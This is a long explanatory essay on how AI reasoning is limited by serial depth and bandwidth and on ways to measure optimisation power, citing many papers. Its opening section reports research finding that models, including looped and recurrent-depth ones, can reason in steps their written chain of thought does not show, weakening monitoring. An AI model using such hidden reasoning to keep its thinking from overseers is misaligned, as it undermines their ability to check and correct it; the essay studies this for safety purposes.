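OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has been a prominent exception since September 2026. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the model uses "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token, which adds steps that nobody can read. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*,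 an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he also said that the depth of current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can take at most about twice as many dependent steps per token as GPT-4, a model from 2023.

Looped language models can repeat their layers for each token, so the number of tokens they write is a poor guide to the number of serial steps they take. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the Ouro models, which can be set to repeat their layers a chosen number of times. Raising the number of repetitions from four to eight doubled the steps per token, but on most tasks the models wrote about the same number of tokens.

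*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that leading ordinary models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down, and could already do so without special training. This ability seems to improve as models improve in general. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI models with lower perplexity, meaning less uncertainty about the next token, were better at reasoning without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence for a strong correlation between low perplexity and this ability.

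A strong model may therefore do in one pass what a weaker one has to write out over several sentences, so counting tokens would underestimate the strong model's steps. But a model may also write less because it needs fewer steps. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thinks newer models write less mainly because they make fewer mistakes and so have fewer to correct. Both effects probably occur, and we can't tell them apart from the length of the text.

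Counting steps can also overestimate depth. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from random noise and remove it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that, under conditions that include a well-trained network and an output of fixed size, such a model can't solve inherently serial problems in any number of rounds if it can't solve them in one. One diffusion model that estimates how far away things are in an image did about as well with 5 rounds as with 100, which suggests that the later rounds mostly refined an answer the model already had.

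### One long chain or many short ones

A model can use a fixed number of tokens for one long piece of reasoning, or for several short ones followed by a vote that selects the most common answer. Liu and colleagues report that on four sets of competition mathematics problems, longer reasoning consistently beat voting with the same number of tokens. On PhD-level science questions, extra votes soon stopped helping, while longer reasoning kept improving the results until the context window was full.

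*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) tests how large the advantage can be, using a task similar to finding the way out of a maze. The model gets a shuffled list of the corridors in two separate mazes with the same layout, plus a starting room and two exits. It has to identify which exit is in the same maze as the starting room. Guessing is right half the time.

The simplest mazes are single paths without junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that each piece of reasoning can look up only the neighbours of one room at a time. If the path has 20 corridors, 19 look-ups are enough to be certain of the answer. With nine or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly one half, because the look-ups reveal nothing that connects the start to an exit. When they tested reasoning models on such paths, voting didn't help until each chain reached a minimum length.

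Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer models on their harder mazes, which have a series of junctions. A short path and a long path both lead from each junction to the next, and a third path is a dead end. Some models were trained only on the shortest route to the exit, and others on a full search, including the wrong turns. The models couldn't look far enough ahead to identify the right path, so those trained on shortest routes had to guess at each junction.

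The first junction has three ways to go, and each later one usually has four, because the unused path from the previous junction leads backwards. With five stages, the chance of guessing the shortest route is 1 in 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1 in 768. The models trained on shortest routes solved 0% of these mazes, and those trained on full searches solved all of them. Someone who ran the guessing model repeatedly and could recognise a correct route would need about 1,800 attempts for a 90% chance of finding one. Each extra stage would multiply that number by four, but would make a full search only a little longer. In the three-stage mazes, where Mirtaheri and colleagues tried repeated attempts, the success rates closely followed this kind of calculation.

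Three much larger models, each with 32 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern on small mazes. They needed about 1,000 tokens of reasoning to do noticeably better than chance, partly because they used many tokens to describe their plans. Once their reasoning passed that length, extra attempts became more useful.

Training can lead a model to get better results by reasoning for longer. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that solved 21% of the three-stage mazes and trained it further on its own successful attempts. After four rounds, it solved 92% and its reasoning was longer. Some of the successful attempts had included backtracking, which was absent from the original examples.

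These mazes are close to a best case for long reasoning, because the researchers designed them to have no shortcuts. Studies of ordinary mathematics problems have found that longer reasoning is often less accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) had models answer each question several times. On mathematics benchmarks, the answer with the shortest reasoning was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The answer with the longest reasoning was right less often than a random one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that on some competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning up to a point, then fell.

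These results are compatible with the maze results. A model that goes wrong often keeps writing, so a long answer to a given question is often a sign of trouble, just as students who take longest over an easy exam question are often stuck. Stopping the model early wouldn't necessarily improve its answer. If it can't take as many dependent steps as the problem requires, it has to guess, but once it has taken them, extra tokens may only give it more chances to make mistakes. Long reasoning also takes more compute per token, because the model has to take account of everything it has written so far.

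### How memory bandwidth limits speed

When a language model produces a token, the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, which often takes much longer than the arithmetic. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters can take up 16 gigabytes. A single H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes per second from its main memory, so reading all the parameters once takes 16 / 3,350 seconds, or about 4.8 milliseconds. That limits a single conversation to about 210 tokens per second.

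Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 16 billion in total. The H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the arithmetic takes about 16 microseconds. If arithmetic were the only limit, the model could produce about 60,000 tokens per second. In practice, the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

The usual remedy is to serve many conversations together. Once the chip has loaded a parameter from memory, it can use it for one token in each of 300 conversations in about the same time as for a single conversation. Total output rises to around 60,000 tokens per second, but each user still gets at most about 210. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the model's serial speed but leaves plenty of room for parallelism.

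To make a single conversation faster, engineers have to move less data or move it faster. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would raise the limit to about 840 tokens per second, with some loss of accuracy. Engineers can also divide the model among several chips so that each reads only a share of it, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. Liu and colleagues point to the chips made by Cerebras, which are the size of a whole silicon wafer and keep data in very fast memory on the chip. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark runs on these chips.

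### Bandwidth inside the model

A model also has to move information between different parts of the text it is reading. Each token has its own column of calculations, and a mechanism called attention lets later columns take information from earlier ones. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models of any size can accurately pass only a small amount of information this way, and calls this amount the effective bandwidth.

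Their mathematical model is roughly like cutting the input into two parts and giving each to a different person. The first person writes a short summary of the first part without seeing the second. The second person must work out the answer from the summary, the whole second part and a few individual tokens they choose from the first part. They have to choose each token without comparing it with others in the first part. The problem is easy if a summary of fixed length and a fixed number of tokens are enough however long the input is and wherever it is cut, and hard if they have to grow with the input.

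Deciding whether most of 100 hotel reviews are positive is hard in this sense. If the first person has 50 of the reviews, anywhere from 0 to 50 of them could be positive. The second person needs the exact number, because the final result may depend on a single review. Sending that number takes six bits, and the number of bits keeps growing with the number of reviews. Finding one negative review among many positive ones is easy, because the second person can ask for that review.

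| Problem | Example of a question | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Index | What is the 57th item? | Easy |
| Equality | Are these two strings the same? | Easy |
| Match2 | Does any earlier number add up with the last one to a multiple of 100? | Easy |
| Majority | Are there more ones than zeros? | Hard |
| Match3 | Do any two earlier numbers add up with the last one to a multiple of 100? | Hard |
| Reachability | Can one get from A to B by following the arrows? | Hard |
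| Unique | Which item appears exactly once? | Hard if there are many different items |

The majority problem shows that bandwidth and depth are separate limits. Counting votes doesn't take a long chain of steps, and the problem is trivial in the theory of fixed-depth networks. It is hard here only because the count has to be communicated. Tracking five cups as someone swaps them is hard because of depth instead. The cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are always enough to record the current one, but most researchers believe that a fixed number of layers can't track an unlimited number of swaps.

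Schnabel and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini families, at first without written reasoning. Each test had 100 examples designed to rule out shortcuts. The models generally did well on the easy problems at every input length, though Match2 was the most difficult of these. On the hard problems, accuracy was low or fell quickly as the input grew. With 200 items, even the large models did no better than guessing. Larger models did better overall but showed the same decline.

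The pattern held for more realistic tasks too. The models were much better at finding a negative hotel review than at judging whether most reviews were positive. They also had trouble following a chain of assignments in a computer program to find a variable's final value, which is a form of reachability.

Written reasoning can make up for low bandwidth. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with enough written steps, a two-bit summary and three tokens are sufficient for any problem a computer can solve. The model can imitate a simple computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time, so each step needs very little information from earlier. This may take an impractical number of steps. In the experiments, about 250 words of reasoning helped ordinary models only a little. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such limit, did very well on the hard problems, sometimes using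 more than 10,000 tokens.

The theory predicted well which problems would be difficult, but the explanation is less certain. A majority count over 200 items takes at most eight bits, which the hardware could easily carry because each column of a large model contains thousands of numbers. The limit must therefore come from how the models have learned to use the hardware. Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Unlike a chip's memory bandwidth, which is listed in its specifications, a model's effective bandwidth has to be inferred from its mistakes. The models are from 2025 or earlier. Better models can do more without writing, so newer ones may handle longer inputs before they fail.

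## How is optimisation power measured?

Optimisation power measures, in bits, how unlikely an equally good result would have been without the process that produced the actual one. The calculation is short, but it is hard to decide what the goal is, what would have happened otherwise and what counts as part of the system. Different choices can give the same achievement a score of 1 bit or 40 bits.

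### Counting outcomes

Yudkowsky's method in *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from a list of possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the total number of outcomes, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

Suppose a process achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least that good. Because 1/4 = 2^−2, the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. A one-in-a-million result scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

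Each extra bit means a target half the size. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and means that scores for unrelated tasks add up. For example, a process that hits a one-in-eight target (3 bits) on one task and a one-in-four target (2 bits) on another has hit a joint target of one in 32 (5 bits).

The score also measures how surprising a result should be to someone who thinks nothing is steering events. A 20-bit result should surprise them about as much as 20 heads in a row. High scores are therefore usually good evidence of an optimiser. But a reader of the essay pointed out that if any optimiser in the area would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there isn't one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

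Even picking one of eight outcomes at random scores 1.1 bits on average, so a single 2-bit result is weak evidence of skill.

### What would have happened otherwise

Counting treats every outcome as equally likely, which makes it easy to inflate the score. Suppose someone adds a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break down, and ranks them all last. Any process that leaves physics alone then looks like a superb optimiser. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay from 2023, therefore replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the process doesn't act:

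optimisation power = −log₂(default probability of an outcome at least as good)

The discussion under the essay gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimisation power.

A forecaster doesn't know the outcome, so the essay also defines the expected optimisation power of an action, which is the average score of the outcomes it may lead to. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the room as it was, the action's expected power is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 0, or 9.9 bits.

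The default probabilities describe the room without the robot, so learning how the robot works doesn't change them. Someone who knew exactly how it worked would expect the tidy room, but could still credit the robot with power. For small scores, one could also estimate the default by experiment, leaving identical rooms untidy and counting how many become tidy. This answers the objection that the probabilities exist only in an observer's mind. For an 11-bit score, though, one would have to watch several thousand rooms to see even a few become tidy, and for 40 bits it would take trillions. Large scores therefore have to rest on a theory of what would have happened without the robot.

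Another reader imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The scores for pressing them can be very different. If by default someone presses one of the buttons at random, choosing the first scores 1 bit and choosing the second scores 0. Suppose instead that by default nobody presses either button, and that the best possible world would then come about with a probability of one in a trillion, and something at least as good as a taco with a probability of one in a thousand. Pressing the first button then scores about 40 bits, and pressing the second scores about 10.

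Both calculations are legitimate, but one measures the choice between the buttons and the other measures the person together with the machinery behind the buttons. The reader also complained that finding the right default is most of the problem, because a taco is much easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. That is true, so the default has to describe the surroundings too.

People often use an ordinary human as the default without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that this is why many observers saw no progress in AI. A machine that finds a solution obvious to any person scores close to zero against a human default, even if random guessing would almost never have found that solution.

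### Value, brute force and difficulty

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a different difficulty in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). An AI system might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better, and nobody would need to fear such a system. Readers replied that this would be due to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 99% of the maximum, one bit of optimisation is enough to find one of them, and a hundred more bits can add at most 1% of the maximum.

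The reply is right about what the bits measure, but ignoring value can produce misleading rankings when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that an untreated illness kills a third of patients, leaves a third with a slight limp and lets a third recover fully. One treatment leaves every patient with a limp. Two-thirds of untreated patients do at least that well, so it scores 0.58 bits. A second treatment cures half the patients, which scores 1.58 bits for each, and kills the other half, which scores zero. Its expected score is higher, at 0.79 bits, although nearly everyone would choose the first treatment.

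Ranks are also awkward for processes that continue over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that one can't add up the ranks of successive states, only pick out a particular state, such as the worst or the median.

Armstrong's readers also argued that exhaustive search would get the maximum score. If a lock has a million possible codes, a program that tries them all will open it and score 20 bits without any cleverness. Armstrong replied that a real search has to finish in time. At one code per second, the program needs up to 11.6 days. If the lock's owner comes back after ten minutes, the program will have tried only 600 codes and will almost certainly score 0.

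Armstrong's critic objected that the same program would then have one score for ten minutes and another for ten years. Armstrong accepted this and said that the score belongs to a particular system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. This seems to be the right way to understand the measure. It also makes it sensible to ask whether a system's features predict its score, because its memory and speed are then part of the system being scored.

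A harder objection is that the measure doesn't distinguish easy problems from difficult ones. Suppose one program has to find the 20-bit number that must be added to one given number to get another. A second program has to find true-or-false values for 20 variables that make a logical formula true (a satisfiability problem). If each problem has exactly one solution, both programs score 20 bits for finding it among about a million possibilities. But a pocket calculator can solve the first problem, while most computer scientists believe no fast method solves every large satisfiability problem.

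A similar example under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compares writing ten million identical bits with writing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two sequences solve the first task, so it counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. The song has many more solutions and so counts as fewer bits, although most programmers would find it far harder. Yudkowsky replied that people immediately think of a short program for the first task, but someone who could only submit random sequences and hear "yes" or "no" would find the song easier.

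So the bits measure how small the target is, and how hard it is to hit depends on the search method. Yudkowsky would measure difficulty separately, by how hard it is to find a program that solves the problem. One can also test the same system on many problems. The calculator would score 20 bits on subtraction and almost zero on logical formulas.

### Why utilities do not settle it

Economists represent preferences between gambles with utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes so that the preferred gamble has the higher average. Utilities could put the safer treatment first, but they are hard to build into the measure because their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by 100 or adding 90 to each leaves all the agent's choices the same.

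A gain of 3 units can therefore become a gain of 300 without any change in what the agent wants or achieves. Percentage gains can also change. A rise from 10 to 15 is a 50% gain, but adding 90 to every utility makes it a rise from 100 to 105, which is a 5% gain.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. It calculates what share of the default expected utility above that minimum comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is the negative logarithm of that share. Changing the zero or unit of the utility scale no longer affects the score, but adding an impossible outcome can. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 4. The best one contributes four-fifths of the total, so achieving it scores 0.32 bits. If we add an outcome with a utility of −995 and no chance of happening, the three utilities measured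 from the new minimum are 995, 996 and 999. The best outcome then contributes about a third of the total, and the score rises to 1.58 bits.

The essay says that a bad enough outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but in this example the score rises towards log₂ 3, the value that ranks alone would give. In both cases an impossible event changes the score, which is enough to rule out the formula.

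In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth treats optimising as changing the world so that its description gets shorter. The descriptions use a code that gives short descriptions to the states an agent wants and long ones to the rest. For someone building a house, a finished house would have a short description and a pile of timber a long one.

One can turn utilities into such a code by giving each state a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. A state with probability *p* then takes −log₂ *p* bits to describe. With utilities of 0, 1 and 3, the probabilities are 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11, and the descriptions take 3.46, 2.46 and 0.46 bits. Moving from the worst state to the best saves 3 bits, which equals the gain in utility. If one doubles the utilities, the same move saves 6 bits. Wentworth notes that his definition allows this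 rescaling, so it explains what maximising utility amounts to but doesn't give a fixed scale for measuring power.

There is a general reason why these attempts fail. Suppose a measure has to meet all of these requirements:

- Changing the zero or unit of the utilities doesn't affect it.
- It is zero when expected utility stays at its default level, and it rises whenever expected utility rises.
- The score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its outcomes.
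- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce only small changes in the score.

Any such measure is provably the gain in expected utility divided by some yardstick, such as the gap between two reference outcomes. This ratio is often useful, but someone has to choose the yardstick, and the ratio isn't a new quantity in the way that Shannon's measure of information was.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the requirement about averages. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce at least as much expected utility as the system does. In its published form, raising the chance of success from 50% to 75% scores about 0.2 bits. But guaranteed success scores infinity whenever failure was possible by default, so the measure can't distinguish between two systems that always succeed.

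Some recent theoretical papers treat power as a given parameter instead of measuring it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an optimiser a power *k*. At *k* = 0 the optimiser leaves the default distribution unchanged, and as *k* grows, it shifts probability towards the most valuable states. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar parameter for how far an agent's behaviour can move from a uniformly random choice. These definitions work for proving theorems about more and less powerful agents, but they don't include a way to find *k* for a real system. Doubling *k* also needn't mean doubling the power, since *k*² would meet the same conditions as *k*.

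### Averaging over many environments

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a formula for their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

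The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program, 1/1,024. A perfect result in the second adds about as much to the agent's score as an extra 0.008 of reward in the first.

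Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so some have to count more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Weighting by simplicity is also a poor match for most practical purposes. For example, an employer cares about the problems that come up at work, even if describing them would take a long program.

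No computer can calculate the formula exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned it into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs in a very simple programming language to use as environments. Short programs come up more often, so simpler environments automatically get more weight. Each program returned rewards between −100 and 100, and they ran it again with the reward signs reversed so that an agent acting at random would average 0.

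In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected. The random agent scored lowest, and the next lowest was a simple agent that only tracked the average reward for each action. The best was MC-AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and plans ahead. But it learned slowly and no longer ranked first in shorter trials. More planning per turn consistently raised its score, while having its model look further back seemed to stop helping after a depth of 8.

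AIQ also depends on the programming language. A language that makes lists easy to write would give more weight to environments built from lists. Legg and Veness found similar results after several small changes to their language, but they didn't try a completely different one.

Both measures avoid the problem with utilities because the tester sets the rewards, all on the same scale. However, they measure how well an agent pursues the goals it is given, while optimisation power can concern the agent's own goals. *Universal Intelligence* also places no limit on the agent's computation. Under its definition, an agent may try every possibility between turns without penalty, so exhaustive search can again do very well.

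### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so an intelligent system must also work in many domains and use few resources.

He soon admitted that dividing optimisation power by resources, as he had suggested in *Optimization*, was naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second is probably much better designed. Bits are logarithms, so the second mind hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computation.

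Hanson proposed using a production function, which describes how output depends on all the inputs together. Economists can use it to calculate how much output would rise with a little more of one input. Yudkowsky replied that this still divides output by resources, only in smaller steps, and that minds lack the market prices that let economists compare inputs. If an AI system would trade two units of processing for one of memory, that may be because memory is worth more or because the system wastes its processing.

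He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. A mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations ranks above one that gets 30 bits from two trillion, because it achieves more with fewer operations. The minds with 40 and 80 bits can't be ranked against each other. Hanson's suggestion is more useful than any ratio for predicting results, since it keeps the inputs separate and allows their effects to depend on each other. A reader added that a good mind should also be able to use extra resources, which a single measurement can't show.

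### What to fix before making a prediction

Suppose a program searches 1,024 air fares and books the second cheapest. If every fare was equally likely by default, the chance of getting one at least as good was 2 in 1,024, so the program scores 9 bits. The table shows how changing one detail of the case affects the score.

| Choice | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The traveller cares only about speed, and half the flights are at least as fast | 1 bit |
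| Possible outcomes | The list includes another 1,024 fares, all more expensive | 10 bits |
| Default | The traveller would have found a fare this cheap a quarter of the time | 2 bits |
| System | The program has no way to pay, so it can't book anything | 0 bits |
| Time limit | The sale ends before the program finishes, and only the most expensive fare is left | 0 bits |
| Number of tasks | The program does equally well on ten unrelated trips | 90 bits in total |

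The zero for the program that can't pay assumes that having no ticket is the worst outcome.

The goal must be identified with particular care, because in hindsight one can always find a ranking of outcomes that puts whatever happened at the top. One of Armstrong's readers joked that if we looked for the goal a system achieves best, we would conclude that everyone wants the laws of physics to hold, since that goal is always achieved. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the goal from some of the system's behaviour and testing it on the rest. If the inferred goal doesn't help to predict what the system does next, there is no reason to call the system an optimiser.

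Skill must also be able to affect the outcome of the task. Memory and speed don't improve a player's chances in fair roulette, but they help a little in blackjack and can decide a game of chess.

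## Can optimisation power be calculated from the features?

One can calculate optimisation power from the features for some problems. If a system works by pure trial and error, its speed, its number of copies and the time it has are enough. For most problems, one also has to know how the problem is structured and whether the system's method uses that structure. For example, a thousand checks are more than enough to open a lock with a 40-digit code if the lock shows whether each digit is right, but almost useless if it shows only whether the whole code is right.

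### The best of many random tries

Suppose a program generates random bridge designs and keeps the strongest. If it tries 1,000 designs, the best will typically be among the top 1 in 1,000 of all possible designs. Since log₂ 1,000 is about 10, the program scores about 10 bits against a default of one random design. The exact average is slightly higher, because the best design is occasionally much better than one in a thousand:

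| Random tries | Average score of the best, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 |
| 1 million | 20.8 |
| 1 billion | 30.7 |

The number of tries equals the program's speed multiplied by the number of copies and the time available. Doubling any of these adds about one bit of optimisation power, whatever the values of the others, so in this case the features have separate effects. Each extra bit takes as many tries as all the earlier bits together, so the number of tries needed per bit keeps rising.

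The calculation assumes that the copies produce different designs. A thousand copies of a program that all produce the same design have made only one try. The calculation also assumes that the system can recognise the best design. If it picks one of its 1,000 designs at random, it scores 1.4 bits on average, the same as if it had tried only once.

Knowledge can replace tries. A designer whose every attempt falls in the top 1/1,024 of designs starts with a lead of 10 bits, and a program that guesses at random would need about 1,024 times as many tries to keep up. *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?* (Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter) includes this trade-off in its definition of a problem's difficulty, which is the length in bits of a program that solves the problem plus the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time, using whichever program makes the total smallest. Searching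 through a million candidates adds about 20 bits to the total through running time, and writing the answer into the program instead typically adds about 20 bits through length. The program must also prove that its answer is correct, because otherwise a program that just printed the answer would make most problems look easy.

### Three locks

Suppose three locks each have a code of 40 binary digits. A random guess has a chance of 1 in 2^40, or about one in 1.1 trillion, of being right. Opening any of the locks is therefore worth 40 bits, but the locks give different feedback:

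- The *silent lock* opens if the whole code is right and otherwise gives no feedback.
- The *digit lock* lets people check any single digit.
- The *sequence lock* lets people check whether a guess for the first few digits is right. If it is wrong, the lock doesn't show which digit is to blame.

Opening the silent lock takes up to 1.1 trillion tries. Copies can fully replace speed, because a thousand checkers who each try a million codes per second finish as soon as one checker who tries a billion per second. A nearly correct code earns no score, unlike a nearly optimal bridge. The best of a billion random bridge designs scores about 31 bits, but a billion codes have only about a 0.1% chance of opening the lock, so the expected score is about 0.04 bits.

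The digit lock takes 40 checks, one for each digit. Forty checkers can do them all in one round, so adding more would not make it faster.

With the sequence lock, a single checker has to work from left to right. They guess that the first digit is 1, and if that is wrong, it must be 0. They do the same for each later digit, so the whole code takes 40 rounds. A team can move faster by trying several continuations at once. The first ten digits have 1,024 possibilities, and 1,023 checkers can test all but one of them in a single round. If none of those is right, the remaining one must be. Each later round gives the next ten digits, so the team needs four rounds.

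The team can't do better than this in the worst case. If two guesses for the start of the code are both right, one must be the beginning of the other. The results of a round therefore depend only on which guess, if any, is the longest right one. With *K* checkers, a round has at most *K* + 1 possible results, which is enough to identify log₂(*K* + 1) digits.

| Checkers | Silent lock, most rounds needed | Digit lock | Sequence lock |
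|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 trillion | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 370 billion | 14 | 20 |
| 1,023 | 1.1 billion | 1 | 4 |
| 1,048,575 | 1 million | 1 | 2 |

On the sequence lock, 1,023 checkers are only as good as one checker who is ten times as fast. They also make 4,092 checks in total, compared with 40 for the single checker.

Suppose a system can make 1,000 checks one after another before the lock's owner comes back. It will certainly open the digit lock and the sequence lock, scoring 40 bits on each. Its chance of opening the silent lock is about one in a billion. The system's memory, speed and parallelism are the same in all three cases.

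A system's method matters too. A program that only tries complete codes will do no better on the digit lock than on the silent lock, because it never gets the feedback that would help. The difference between this program and a good one may be a few lines of code, which would barely show up in a list of the system's resources.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, applies when a problem has a finite number of candidate solutions and every way of assigning values to them is equally likely. On average, all methods that never check the same candidate twice then do equally well after the same number of checks. In this sense, there is no single best method that forecasters could assume a capable system uses.

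For example, suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Anyone who opens two different boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight. This is true whichever boxes they open, and whether or not they choose the second based on what was in the first.

Some methods can still be better than others in practice, because almost all the problems the theorem averages over have no pattern. In a landscape like this, knowing the height at one spot wouldn't help predict the height a metre away, so walking uphill would be no better than jumping around at random. Real landscapes are mostly continuous, and a method that relies on this will usually beat one that doesn't.

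It also doesn't show that resources are useless. If all problems were equally likely, performance would depend only on how many different candidates a system checked, not on its method, so speed and number of copies would predict performance very well. They predict it less well in the real world because real problems have structure, and some systems use that structure better than others.

As Alpcan and colleagues point out, the theorem is about problems where the optimiser doesn't have the formula for the values and can only check candidates. Suppose the task is to find the number between −1 and 1 that makes 3*x*² + *x* as large as possible, to within 0.001. Someone who can only test numbers has to try about 2,000 of them. Someone who can see the formula and knows some calculus has to compare only three: the two ends of the range, and −1/6, where the curve is flat. The values are 2 at −1,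 4 at 1 and −1/12 at −1/6, so the answer is 1.

### How much is an observation worth?

The feedback from a lock is a kind of observation. A check on the digit lock gives one bit about the code, while a failed try on the silent lock gives almost none. This suggests that bandwidth might be the feature that limits optimisation power, and a theorem confirms this for one kind of result.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a controller that tries to make a system's state more predictable. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 40 bits for a random 40-digit binary code. They compare a blind controller, which acts without observing the system, with one that observes it first. Their result is:

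uncertainty removed ≤ most that a blind controller could remove + information about the state

All three quantities are in bits. An observed bit can therefore improve on the best blind controller by at most one bit.

The paper's simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, which the controller can flip or leave alone. If the controller can't see the switch, the switch stays equally likely to be in either position. If it can, it can make sure the switch ends up at 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is right 90% of the time gives the controller about 0.53 bits of information, and flipping the switch whenever the sensor reads 1 removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. But if the controller also had a button that always sets the switch to 0, it could remove the full bit of uncertainty without a sensor.

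The bound can set a minimum bandwidth for a task. In some chaotic systems, small uncertainties double at every step, whatever action the controller takes. The controller then needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing, and more computing power can't make up for a sensor that supplies less.

However, some information may not be fully useful until more arrives. Suppose a computer picks a random string of five binary digits and a player tries to match it. The computer prints 00000 if the player succeeds, and its own string otherwise. A player who sees the first four digits and guesses that the last is 1 can reduce the uncertainty about the printout from 5 bits to 2.8. Seeing the fifth digit as well lets them remove the remaining 2.8 bits. This doesn't violate the bound, because the bound limits the total reduction from all the information, not the reduction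 from each additional bit.

The baseline is the most a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, explains that this is necessary because an observation changes the distribution the controller faces, and a blind action may work better on the new distribution. But a high baseline can make the bound uninformative. The bound also covers only a single step of control, although others have extended it to more general costs, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

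The theorem can also be used in reverse. *Proof Explained* points out that if a system removes more uncertainty than any blind controller could, it must have information about its surroundings. This is a useful test of whether a system responds to the world, but a predictable outcome isn't necessarily a good one. For example, someone who wants to go for a walk without getting wet can give up the walk and stay at home, which removes all uncertainty without requiring a weather forecast.

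John Wentworth, who proposed the description-length view of optimisation, asked more broadly how many bits of optimisation a system can gain by observing one more bit. He assigned the system a random goal and measured how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. For example, a system that can reliably bring about any one of 1,024 outcomes has 10 bits of control by this measure. He conjectured that observing one more bit could add at most one bit of control.

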